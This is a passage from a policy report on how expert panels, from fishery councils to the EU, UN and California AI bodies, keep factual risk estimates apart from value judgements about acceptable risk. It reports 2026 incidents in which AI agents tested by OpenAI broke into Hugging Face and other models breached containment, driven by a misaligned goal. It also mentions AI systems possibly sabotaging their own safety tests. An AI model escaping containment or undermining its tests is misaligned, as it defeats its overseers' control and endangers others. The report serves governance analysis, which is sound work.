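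The staff report also discusses raising the cap to 0.499, which would almost eliminate the cut. The scientific committee would first have to confirm that it did not need to change σ in response. But σ is meant to describe how well scientists know the stock, which doesn't change when the council accepts more risk. If the committee raised σ to offset a P* it thought reckless, it would be overruling the council's value judgement and presenting that decision as science.

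Some information could go under either heading. The CCIEA team (2024), a group of ecosystem scientists, described "risk tables" that record climate and ecosystem concerns about a stock. According to the staff report, the council's advisers have discussed using these tables to adjust P*, σ or both. If warm water may be harming young fish, the scientists could treat that as a reason to doubt the estimate, or the council could treat it as a reason to be careful.

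A new rubric would make the committee's choice more visible, though it would still require judgement. The council's *Draft Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process* (September 2026) would require assessors and reviewers to categorise each stock by the quality of its data, the fit of the model and the state of the ecosystem, and to document their reasons. For a stock with good data, σ could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In the example above, the choice between the highest and lowest of these values makes a difference of 59 tonnes, while the council's choice between 0.45 and 0.40 makes a difference of 58 tonnes. On the East Coast, the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV Guidance Document* (2020) records that fishing interests, the council and even the scientific committee had questioned the reasons behind the uncertainty values for different stocks.

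In a recent dispute over widow rockfish, the Pacific Fishery Management Council could argue for a more gradual decline in the catch, but it could not simply vote for a larger catch than the ceiling allowed. After a new assessment of the stock, the default ceiling fell from 11,237 tonnes in 2025 to 4,596 in 2027. In November 2025 the council asked for a forecast with catch limits of 8,842 tonnes in 2027 and 7,958 in 2028, and asked staff to explore with the committee how much discretion there was to recommend other ceilings (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2025). The following April, it dropped an option with a constant limit of 8,400 tonnes and added one based on the overfishing level that the committee recommended (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026).

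### The same formula for an AI threshold

Suppose a regulator sets a capability threshold at a twofold uplift and accepts a 5% chance that a model that passes the test is really above the threshold. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.42, and its published interval implies a σ of about 0.32 on the log scale. For a 5% tolerance, z is −1.645, so a model passes only if its estimated uplift is below 2 × exp(−1.645 × 0.32), or about 1.18. The models in the trial would fail. If the regulator accepted a 20% chance instead, the limit would be about 1.53 and they would pass.

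They could also pass under the 5% rule with a better test. A trial about four times as large would roughly halve σ and raise the pass mark to about 1.54. This is an advantage of the method, because it gives a developer that wants to release a model a reason to pay for good evidence. The usual significance test gives the developer a reason to run a small trial, since small trials rarely find a significant effect.

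The 0.32 covers only the statistical error in one trial, not doubts about whether the participants used the models well or whether the tasks resembled a real attack. If evaluators raised σ to 0.5 to allow for those doubts, the pass mark would fall to 0.88. A model could then pass only if novices appeared to do worse with it than with the internet alone, so the method would block nearly every model, safe or dangerous. That might be the right policy, but the regulator should choose it deliberately.

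P* also doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* criticizes the fishery rule on this point, since risk includes the severity of overfishing as well as its probability. With a P* of 0.45 and a σ of 0.5, the chance that the ceiling is more than double the true overfishing level is about 7%. With a σ of 2.0 it is about 32%, though the council has accepted the same P*. For an AI model, an official would want to know the chance of a tenfold uplift as well as of anything over twofold.

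### Conditional advice

When nobody has chosen a tolerance, a panel can still help by giving a separate answer for each tolerance the decision-maker might choose. In the invented example from the start, 20 attempted attacks a year carried a yearly risk of 0.0002 before any AI model was involved. The threshold is the accepted risk divided by that starting risk.

| Accepted yearly risk | Threshold with 20 attempts a year | Threshold with 40 attempts a year |
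|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | Twofold uplift | No uplift at all |
| 0.001 | Fivefold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.002 | Tenfold | Fivefold |

The decision-maker chooses the row, while the right column is a matter of fact. Doubling the number of attempts halves every threshold. In the top row, the starting risk already uses up the whole allowance, so a model that helped attackers even slightly would cross the threshold.

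The table also shows when a factual disagreement matters to the decision. A model that triples attackers' chances creates a yearly risk of 0.0006 with 20 attempts or 0.0012 with 40. An official who would accept 0.002 can treat the model as below the threshold without knowing how many attempts there are, and one who would accept only 0.0004 can treat it as above. Only an official whose limit lies between 0.0006 and 0.0012 needs better intelligence on the attackers. Officials may also find it easier to say that their limit is "certainly more than 0.0012" than to give an exact figure.

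Fishery scientists use the same device. Under the council's draft terms, a decision table sets several models of the stock against several levels of catch, and the team that advises on management can ask for options more relevant to the council. Letting the team ask addresses a weakness of conditional advice, since whoever picks the options influences the choice. People offered three options often settle on the middle one. A panel that lists 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.002 may nudge an official towards 0.001, while one that lists 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 may nudge the same official towards 0.002.

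Conditional tables also grow quickly. With three possible values for each attacker's chance of success, this one would have 18 cells. Adding three values for how many attackers would get access to the model would bring it to 54. Panels can shrink a table by assigning probabilities to the columns. If the experts think 20 and 40 attempts are equally likely, the expected starting risk is 0.0003, and an accepted risk of 0.001 gives a threshold of about 3.3. But then the panel needs a trustworthy way to get probabilities from its members.

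### Asking experts for probabilities

Jeffrey thought scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, but he had no procedure for a group whose members disagree. Structured elicitation is such a procedure, in which each expert gives numbers in a fixed format so that one confident or senior member does not dominate the group.

In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 seed questions, about 18 of the expert's ranges should contain the true value. The organisers score the experts on how well their ranges match the true values and on how narrow the ranges are, then give high scorers more weight on the questions the panel was set up to answer.

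Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. On a score that combined accuracy with narrowness of the ranges, it beat simple averaging in 26 of the 33. But most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and on accuracy alone the simple average did better. The choice between them therefore isn't purely technical, because a decision-maker who mainly fears overconfident experts might reasonably prefer the simple average, with its wider ranges.

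The weights given to experts can change the panel's conclusion. Suppose one expert puts the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Their plain average is 22.5%, but if the first expert did much better on the seed questions and gets three quarters of the weight, the average falls to about 14%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should treat the threshold as crossed when the probability is above about 17%. Only the plain average is above that level. The panel should choose its weighting rule before anyone gives an answer, and publish the separate estimates next to the combined one.

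The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is simpler to run and does not require seed questions. Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons for the differences, and make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these. The discussion isn't meant to produce agreement, but it often reveals that people have read the question differently, such as when one thought "novice" meant a schoolchild and another a biology graduate.

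Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and second-round estimates were more accurate than first-round ones. Researchers could check those estimates against outcomes fairly soon, which is much less true of estimates about AI catastrophes.

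In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A regulator could use conditional, factual answers like these, and nobody had to say whether 1.5% was acceptable. Such answers still call for caution, because most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, whereas tests run with the institute's partners suggested that a model had already done so.

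The experts' forecast about capability could be checked, but the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates can't be, at least not in time to matter. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 97% if the first figure is right and about 86% if the second is, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between them. Seed questions are only a partial remedy, because skill at predicting benchmark scores may have little to do with knowing how many terrorists will try to make a virus.

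In another 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate a single step toward harm. The experts used results from Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, to estimate how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. Estimating single steps is probably a better use of expert elicitation than estimating total risk, because later incidents and experiments can correct the estimates sooner.

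### Assessing without prescribing

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has a rule that its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Nobody has a defensible number for many of the findings it must cover, so it uses two fixed vocabularies. The first describes probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The second rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees.

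An AI panel could state both how likely a finding is and how confident it is in that judgment. It might say that a model "very likely" gives novices some help, with medium confidence because only one trial has measured it. An official would then know that the probability is high but might change a lot after a second trial, which 90% alone would not convey. But in experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number was printed next to the word.

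The IPCC also has a way to describe danger without naming a safe limit. The UN climate treaty commits governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, which is as much a value judgement as "significant" in an AI company's threshold. Since 2001 the IPCC has described this danger using five "reasons for concern", which include threats to unique ecosystems, extreme weather and the uneven distribution of harm. For each one, a coloured bar shows how the risk rises with temperature. Governments can then look at the bar for the risk they care about most, such as damage to coral reefs or to the world economy.

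A similar chart for AI could have separate bars for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, with capability on the scale instead of temperature. It would be useful where people disagree about which harms matter most, because nobody has to add the harms together. But its authors must still decide where each bar changes from "moderate" to "high", and that depends partly on which impacts they count as severe. Splitting the value judgement into several smaller ones that readers can inspect is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the judgement.

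The most serious criticism of the IPCC's procedure concerns the summary, which is the only part that most officials read. Government delegates approve it line by line, and although the scientists can block a sentence that contradicts the full report, they can't easily stop delegates from leaving things out. In Berlin in 2014, when delegates reviewed the summary on cutting emissions, they removed figures that grouped countries by income. Some governments objected to the groupings because they implied something about who should bear the cost, though the data were not in dispute. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly about how the process had changed his part of the summary.

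Governments also find it hard to disown a text they have approved word by word. And the deleted figures remained in the full report, where anyone could find them. To get the benefit of approval without most of its drawbacks, an AI panel could let its client question the summary in writing, but publish the whole report whether or not the client liked it. It would be unwise to let a developer approve the text line by line because, unlike the governments in Berlin, it would have no rivals present to object to its cuts.

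### Rewriting the question

All these methods depend on the panel's charge, which is the set of written questions and limits it receives. "Is this model safe to release?" is a bad question because answering it requires an estimate of the danger, an estimate of the benefits and an opinion on how the two compare. A reader can't recover any of these from a yes or no. The table splits the question into parts.

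| Question | Kind | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the model raise novices' success at the specified laboratory tasks, and how wide is the plausible range? | Technical | Panel |
| What is the probability that the true uplift is more than twofold? More than tenfold? | Technical | Panel |
| How would the yearly risk change with open release, with a filter, and with access for vetted users only? | Technical, under stated assumptions | Panel |
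| How much added risk is acceptable in return for the expected benefits? | Value | Decision-maker |
| How many needless delays are worth accepting to avoid one dangerous release? | Value | Decision-maker |
| Is there a serious danger that these questions leave out? | Open | Panel |

The last question lets the panel raise dangers that nobody planned for. The answer to the second question stays useful even if the decision-maker later changes the standard of evidence, as the FDA did with aducanumab. If the panel recommends a range, the charge should also require it to say whether each end is a finding or a judgement, something the ozone committee failed to do in 2006.

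The decision-maker should answer the value questions before seeing the results. But if panel members know those answers, they may adjust their estimates to get the outcome they prefer. An expert who thinks a pause would be foolish, and knows that an estimate of 5% would trigger one, can say 4%. To make this harder, the decision-maker could write down its risk tolerance and leave it with a third party until the panel has reported. Experts could still guess the threshold, but they would find it harder to adjust their estimates just enough to change the outcome.

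Even the technical answers will contain value assumptions, so the charge should require members to label them. Each label should state the choice, the reason for it, the main alternative and the effect of switching. For example, a panel might write: "We assumed that attackers practise with the model for 40 hours, because we would rather overestimate the danger than miss it. With four hours, our estimate falls from 2.6-fold to 1.8-fold." If the threshold is twofold, this assumption determines whether the estimate exceeds it, and an official who disagrees with the panel's caution can see what to ask about.

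The panel can keep the list usable by ranking its assumptions by how far each one moves the result, with those that could change the verdict at the top. Once someone has set a threshold, the panel can do this without knowing the official's wider aims. The fishery council goes further and specifies some of the alternatives in advance, which leaves scientists less opportunity to choose a convenient version of the model. Its draft terms require assessors to rerun their models with certain standard changes, such as a different way of weighting the data, and to explain why they left out any source of data.

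Whoever writes a panel's charge can slant its findings, even if the charge is well written. Someone who wanted a reassuring answer could ask only about novices, knowing that the model mainly helps experts. Ending the charge with an open question makes this harder, as would letting the panel propose changes to the charge before it starts work.

### When there is no number to work with

The fishery rule needs a credible σ, and elicitation needs experts whose probabilities are meaningful, and either may be missing. Under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on a model of the danger or on rough odds, both methods give precise results based on very little evidence. For example, nobody has a record of AI systems sabotaging their own safety tests from which to estimate how likely the next system is to do it. A conditional table remains usable under somewhat more uncertainty because its columns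 need no probabilities, but eventually it needs too many columns, and nobody has thought of some of the possibilities. The panel can then say what would have to be true for each option to go badly, and which options the decision-maker could still reverse. How much to give up to keep a decision reversible is also a value question, but answering it doesn't require invented odds.

A single tolerance also assumes that people agree on how to measure harm. Councils can count tonnes of fish, but for AI, Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold could be based on deaths, economic damage or an event such as a successful cyberattack, and that the choice may itself reflect an ethical view. A limit on expected harm fits best with the view that total welfare is what matters. Someone who thinks a risk is acceptable only if the people exposed have consented to it can't express that as a number for the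 panel to use. The design of the limit can reflect part of this disagreement. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals. Where the limit can't reflect the disagreement, a panel is more honest if it presents separate bars, as the IPCC does, instead of a total.

The most common obstacle may be that officials won't say how much risk they will accept. A fishery council can easily announce that it accepts a 45% chance of overfishing, because a year of overfishing usually means somewhat fewer fish, and the council can correct it after the next assessment. A minister who announced an acceptable yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack would face public criticism for it after the first attack. Officials still have to choose a tolerance when a panel gives conditional advice, but the advice helps because they can pick one of the panel's options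 without defending it as a principle.

When the Pacific fishery council does not select a new P*, the one from the previous cycle applies. An AI regulator could likewise adopt a default tolerance in a quiet period, so that a known rule would apply if no one made a decision later. Without such a default, a panel will feel pressure to supply the missing number itself, as the biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers. The panel should instead deliver the table without a row selected, and record whom it asked to choose and that they did not.

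## How do public panels on AI draw the line?

None of the main public panels on AI has a mandate that separates facts from values as carefully as the Pacific council's fishing rules do. The European Union's Scientific Panel has the most direct role in threshold decisions because it can formally warn regulators about a particular model. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel assess AI in general. California's frontier AI law creates no comparable panel and relies on state agencies to check what developers disclose.

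### The EU panel's tasks and powers

The EU AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 68, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts*, the Commission selects members for their scientific or technical expertise in AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members warn the AI Office about risks, help develop tests of what models can do, advise on which models pose systemic risk, and support the national authorities that enforce the Act. Individual members may also evaluate models for the Commission.

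*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's working rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area gets between one and three members if enough suitable people apply. The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

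The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office about a model. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the panel can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, must agree. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to take measures, or close the alert.

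An early draft of the regulation would have required a larger, qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that this was too strict a requirement for a warning that triggers no automatic action, and the final text requires only a simple majority.

The rapporteur, who leads work on a task, may also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if at least a third of the panel's members agree. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, see the documents. As many as 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it. They would depend on a summary by three colleagues, and on many small choices like those pathologists made when they counted tumours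 in rats.

Members may start work on an alert, or on anything else within the panel's tasks, without waiting for a request. This gives the panel a permanent version of the open question about dangers that nobody planned for. But the regulation leaves most of the practical means with the Commission:

- The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and assigns members to tasks in consultation with the chair.
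- The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat, which proposes the rules of procedure and has to agree to them.
- Experts receive pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides none for work they start themselves.
- Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request a developer's documents, so members who begin their own inquiry apparently need the AI Office's cooperation to get them.

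Even so, no provision lets the Commission stop 31 members from sending an alert.

The public may never hear about an alert, though, because the secretariat does not have to publish it. The secretariat must publish the members' names, declarations of interest, opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets, other confidential business information and anything that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union". The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without naming the model or its developer, along with a summary of what the AI Office decided, but neither proposal is in the final text. The AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to explain publicly why it rejected its ozone panel's advice, so Congress and the courts could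 examine its reasons.

### Value judgements in the EU panel's work

Some of the panel's work needs few value judgements. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law presumes this of any model above its compute threshold. To advise on this, the panel only has to compare one model with others, without judging how dangerous any of them are, because legislators already decided that models at the frontier should carry extra duties.

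The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. Anyone with the data can count these, but the Act has no formula for combining them. Suppose a model is somewhat less capable than frontier models but has ten times as many users. Experts can estimate how much harm each feature makes possible, but whether the result is "equivalent" depends partly on which harms matter most. The panel advises the Commission, which makes the decision and can also change the compute threshold.

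The wording for alerts leaves even more to judgement. "Concrete" and "identifiable" can be read as requiring evidence, so members should be able to describe how the harm would happen. "At Union level" indicates scale but doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. If a model would help criminals shut down two more European hospitals a year, some members would call that a risk at Union level and others a local problem. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) described alerts about "possible systemic risks", which is a lower bar than concrete ones.

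"Reason to suspect" is a standard of evidence, so it involves inductive risk. Suppose all 60 members put the probability that a model poses such a risk at 10%. Twenty-five of them think that missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as a false alarm, so they would vote yes only if the probability were above about 17%. The other 35 think it is nineteen times as bad, so their threshold is 5%. The alert passes by 35 votes to 25, although all the members agree on the probability. If the Commission had appointed five less cautious people in place of five cautious ones, the vote would have been 30 to 30 and the alert would have failed.

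A low bar for alerts makes sense because an alert only starts an assessment, and a false one wastes some staff time and irritates a developer. The panel could state this standard in its rules of procedure, perhaps as a number. It would then be choosing the standard itself, but at least openly and before any particular model came up for a vote.

Expertise in fundamental rights brings values in more directly. The Act requires scientific or technical expertise in AI, and the implementing regulation adds "sociotechnical" expertise and, "as appropriate", expertise in fundamental rights and equality. A human rights lawyer can report how courts have treated a kind of surveillance, which is a matter of fact. But under EU law, an interference with a right may be lawful if it is proportionate to its aim. Judging proportionality means weighing the right against the aim, which is a value judgment even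 when made by someone with legal training.

The Commission has mostly looked for technical experts. *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) mentions the impacts of AI, but its examples of expertise include model evaluation, cybersecurity and compute measurement. The Future of Life Institute wanted the regulation to name ethics and the social sciences too, but the final text does not.

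The panel's remit widens after a successful alert. If the AI Office decides to act, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission "in the adoption of the measures". In the Red Book's terms, the panel has then moved from risk assessment to risk management. The regulation does not make clear whether the three should only predict what each measure would achieve, as an honest broker might, or recommend one. It also does not require the other 57 members to approve the advice.

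### What the EU panel has done so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the AI Office's full powers of investigation began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

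The panel's first urgent business came from a series of incidents in 2026. The largest was in July, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the members discussed loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

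The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), it wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

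Helping to write these questions is a modest task, but it partly determines what regulators will find out. As the Commission describes them, the questions are almost entirely factual. The answers could establish how often containment fails, which anyone estimating the risk would need to know, but the questions don't cover what rate of failure would be tolerable.

The incidents have also raised a legal question, separate from the technical questions and value judgements. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The panel can explain how far an unreleased model differs from the one customers use, but lawyers and eventually judges will have to say whether the difference matters under the Act.

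The Commission's public pages show no opinion or qualified alert from the panel. According to the Commission's notice of 25 November, members were still scoping their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The panel could still have sent the AI Office an alert in confidence. The panel's page also does not show the rules of procedure, which the secretariat must publish once the panel has adopted them.

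The absence of an alert would not mean much here, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and could question the companies without one. An alert would be most useful if the AI Office had overlooked a danger or was reluctant to act. If it was reluctant, publicity would help the panel more than a confidential message.

Some members argue for policies in public. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* (2026) quotes the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, as the chief executive of The Future Society, a policy organisation. In November that organisation and others urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full, up to fines and removing models from the market, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Pielke does not object to open advocacy like this, and members serve in a personal capacity. But a developer that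 became the subject of an alert could easily cite it as grounds for objection, just as a British minister objected to an adviser who criticised policy. Excluding everyone with a public position would be worse, because the panel would lose many of the people who have thought hardest about thresholds. For example, one member, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues on risk thresholds.

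### Stakeholders and ethicists advise separately in the EU

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel. Its members come from companies, universities and civil society, and several public bodies have permanent seats, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. In *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026), the Commission reports that the forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November, one to represent its commercial members and the other its non-commercial members.

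This arrangement is open about members' interests, much as Lindblom thought analysts should be about their own. It also lets the Scientific Panel exclude anyone who works for an AI provider without shutting companies out of the discussion altogether.

The experts could in principle supply the facts while the forum debates how much risk is acceptable, but nobody has asked the forum to do this. In its press release, the Commission describes the forum as a source of "independent technical expertise" on a broad range of issues, such as technical standards and problems in applying the Act. The AI Office proposes topics, and in November it suggested AI companions and AI agents. Work on agents would overlap with the panel's work on loss of control, so the two bodies may advise on the same systems without clearly dividing the questions between them. Their leaders have begun to discuss how to work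 together, including at a meeting of national governments' representatives that the Commission describes in *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The Commission gets openly normative advice from elsewhere. On 16 November its ethics group and its chief scientific advisers published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (2026). It recommends that lower-risk uses of AI move faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones face stronger tests and safeguards, and calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing AI. Evidence alone can't establish that position, and the advisers present it as a recommendation. But it gives the AI Office little help with a particular threshold. No useful model has zero risk, so requiring safety doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

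### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. It reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024), nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the UN and the OECD advise the chair. The principles call for openness, diverse expertise and decisions based on evidence. The report should explain where and why experts disagree, and can record dissenting views if the advisers don't reach a consensus.

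Countries therefore have less control over the text than they do at the IPCC. A government can't remove an awkward figure from the text as easily, but it can more easily ignore the report later because its nominee only gave advice.

The ban on recommendations is workable because no decision about a particular model has to wait for the report. The report can state that experts disagree about how much AI helps novices make biological weapons without saying what to do about it. A regulator facing a release date a week away would have to decide how to act despite that disagreement. The report is still useful for setting thresholds, especially for choosing which harms to track, but readers have to decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

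### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution calls for an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is similar to the IPCC's rule.

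Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, read an early draft of the resolution as calling for work that is "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". They also suggested that a working group agree on a definition of risk and provide possible thresholds for capabilities and risk. The call for objective work is difficult to apply to risk thresholds, because setting one is itself a value judgement.

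Under the proposal, a council of 40 states would have approved the annual report and could have changed its wording by a two-thirds vote. With all 40 voting, 27 states could have overruled the scientists on a purely factual sentence. Morse and colleagues would also have let any state on the council add a footnote of dissent, which is a better way to register a difference in values because it leaves the finding intact.

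The panel published its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), attributes the incident to three simultaneous conditions: an AI system had a misaligned goal, it was able to pursue that goal, and its environment allowed it to. The panel concluded that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

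The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. A panel that assumed either outcome would have decided which side bears the burden of proof without saying so.

The brief's definitions, as usual, contain an unstated judgement. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that obeys 99.9% of commands to stop would ignore 1,000 a day if its users issued a million. Engineers can measure that rate, but whether it counts as reliable depends on what the agent does when it fails to stop and how much of that people will tolerate.

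Non-prescriptive panels also find it hard to avoid making recommendations. In the same press release, panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". This is advice, though few people would object to it. Two days later, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for governments to license frontier AI in a speech to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Security Council could reasonably want his opinion as well as the panel's findings, but it needs to know which it is hearing.

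Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. His involvement can help the three bodies share evidence quickly. But agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate groups would be, because some of the same people may have made the same debatable assumptions each time.

### California and other US states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds.

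Like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the law defines the risks it covers by severity, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but sets no probability threshold. Legislators therefore made part of the value judgement by deciding which harms are bad enough to count, and left developers to decide how likely such a harm may be before they must do more.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims. This is meant to produce better evidence for future laws without fixing rules too early. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make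 sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments, and the attorney general can sue a company. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the views of academics, companies and others, but only the legislature can change the law.

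This separates technical questions from value judgments fairly cleanly, but not completely. The department's annual review covers who must obey the law but not the definition of catastrophic risk. An agency can therefore argue that better algorithms have made the 10²⁶ threshold too high, which is mostly a technical matter, without having to decide whether 50 deaths is the right figure. But the review also covers the revenue limit, and how much to regulate smaller companies is partly a question of fairness.

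Such arrangements depend on a small pool of people. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how quickly the people who advise on a rule can become responsible for enforcing or obeying it, though they do not cast doubt on the report.

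Other Californian proposals would have relied on private verifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Auditors can keep largely to technical questions when they apply someone else's standard, but a certifier that writes its own also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under SB 813 as introduced, that decision would also have affected whether an injured person could win in court.

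Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy run a programme to test advanced models. The bill would create a federal evaluator rather than an independent advisory panel.

### The public bodies compared

None of these bodies has the explicit job of saying how much risk from a model is acceptable. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves much of that judgment to developers. The public panels can therefore keep mostly to technical questions, even if no one else in government has said what level of risk is acceptable.

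| Body | Question put to it | Value judgements allowed | Effect of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Is there reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk? | Not openly invited, but the wording requires some | The AI Office must consider an alert, and may close it |
| EU Advisory Forum | Topics the AI Office proposes, such as AI agents | Yes in practice, through commercial and non-commercial views | The Commission may use or ignore it |
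| EU ethics group and chief scientific advisers | How should the EU govern the next phase of AI? | Yes, openly | General recommendations to the Commission |
| International AI Safety Report | What does the evidence show about advanced AI and its risks? | No policy recommendations | Informs governments, with no decision attached |
| UN scientific panel | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Its reports should not prescribe policy | Informs UN member states |
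| California's Department of Technology | Should the definitions of covered models and developers change? | Some, such as how much to spare smaller companies | The legislature decides |

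## How do AI developers' own advisers and reviewers draw the line?

Public panels on AI mostly leave it to the companies that build the models to decide how much risk is acceptable. Executives make that decision with advice from their own staff and, increasingly, from outside researchers who can see some of the internal evidence. The companies differ in how openly they admit to making this decision and in how much of it outsiders can check.

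### Internal advisers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

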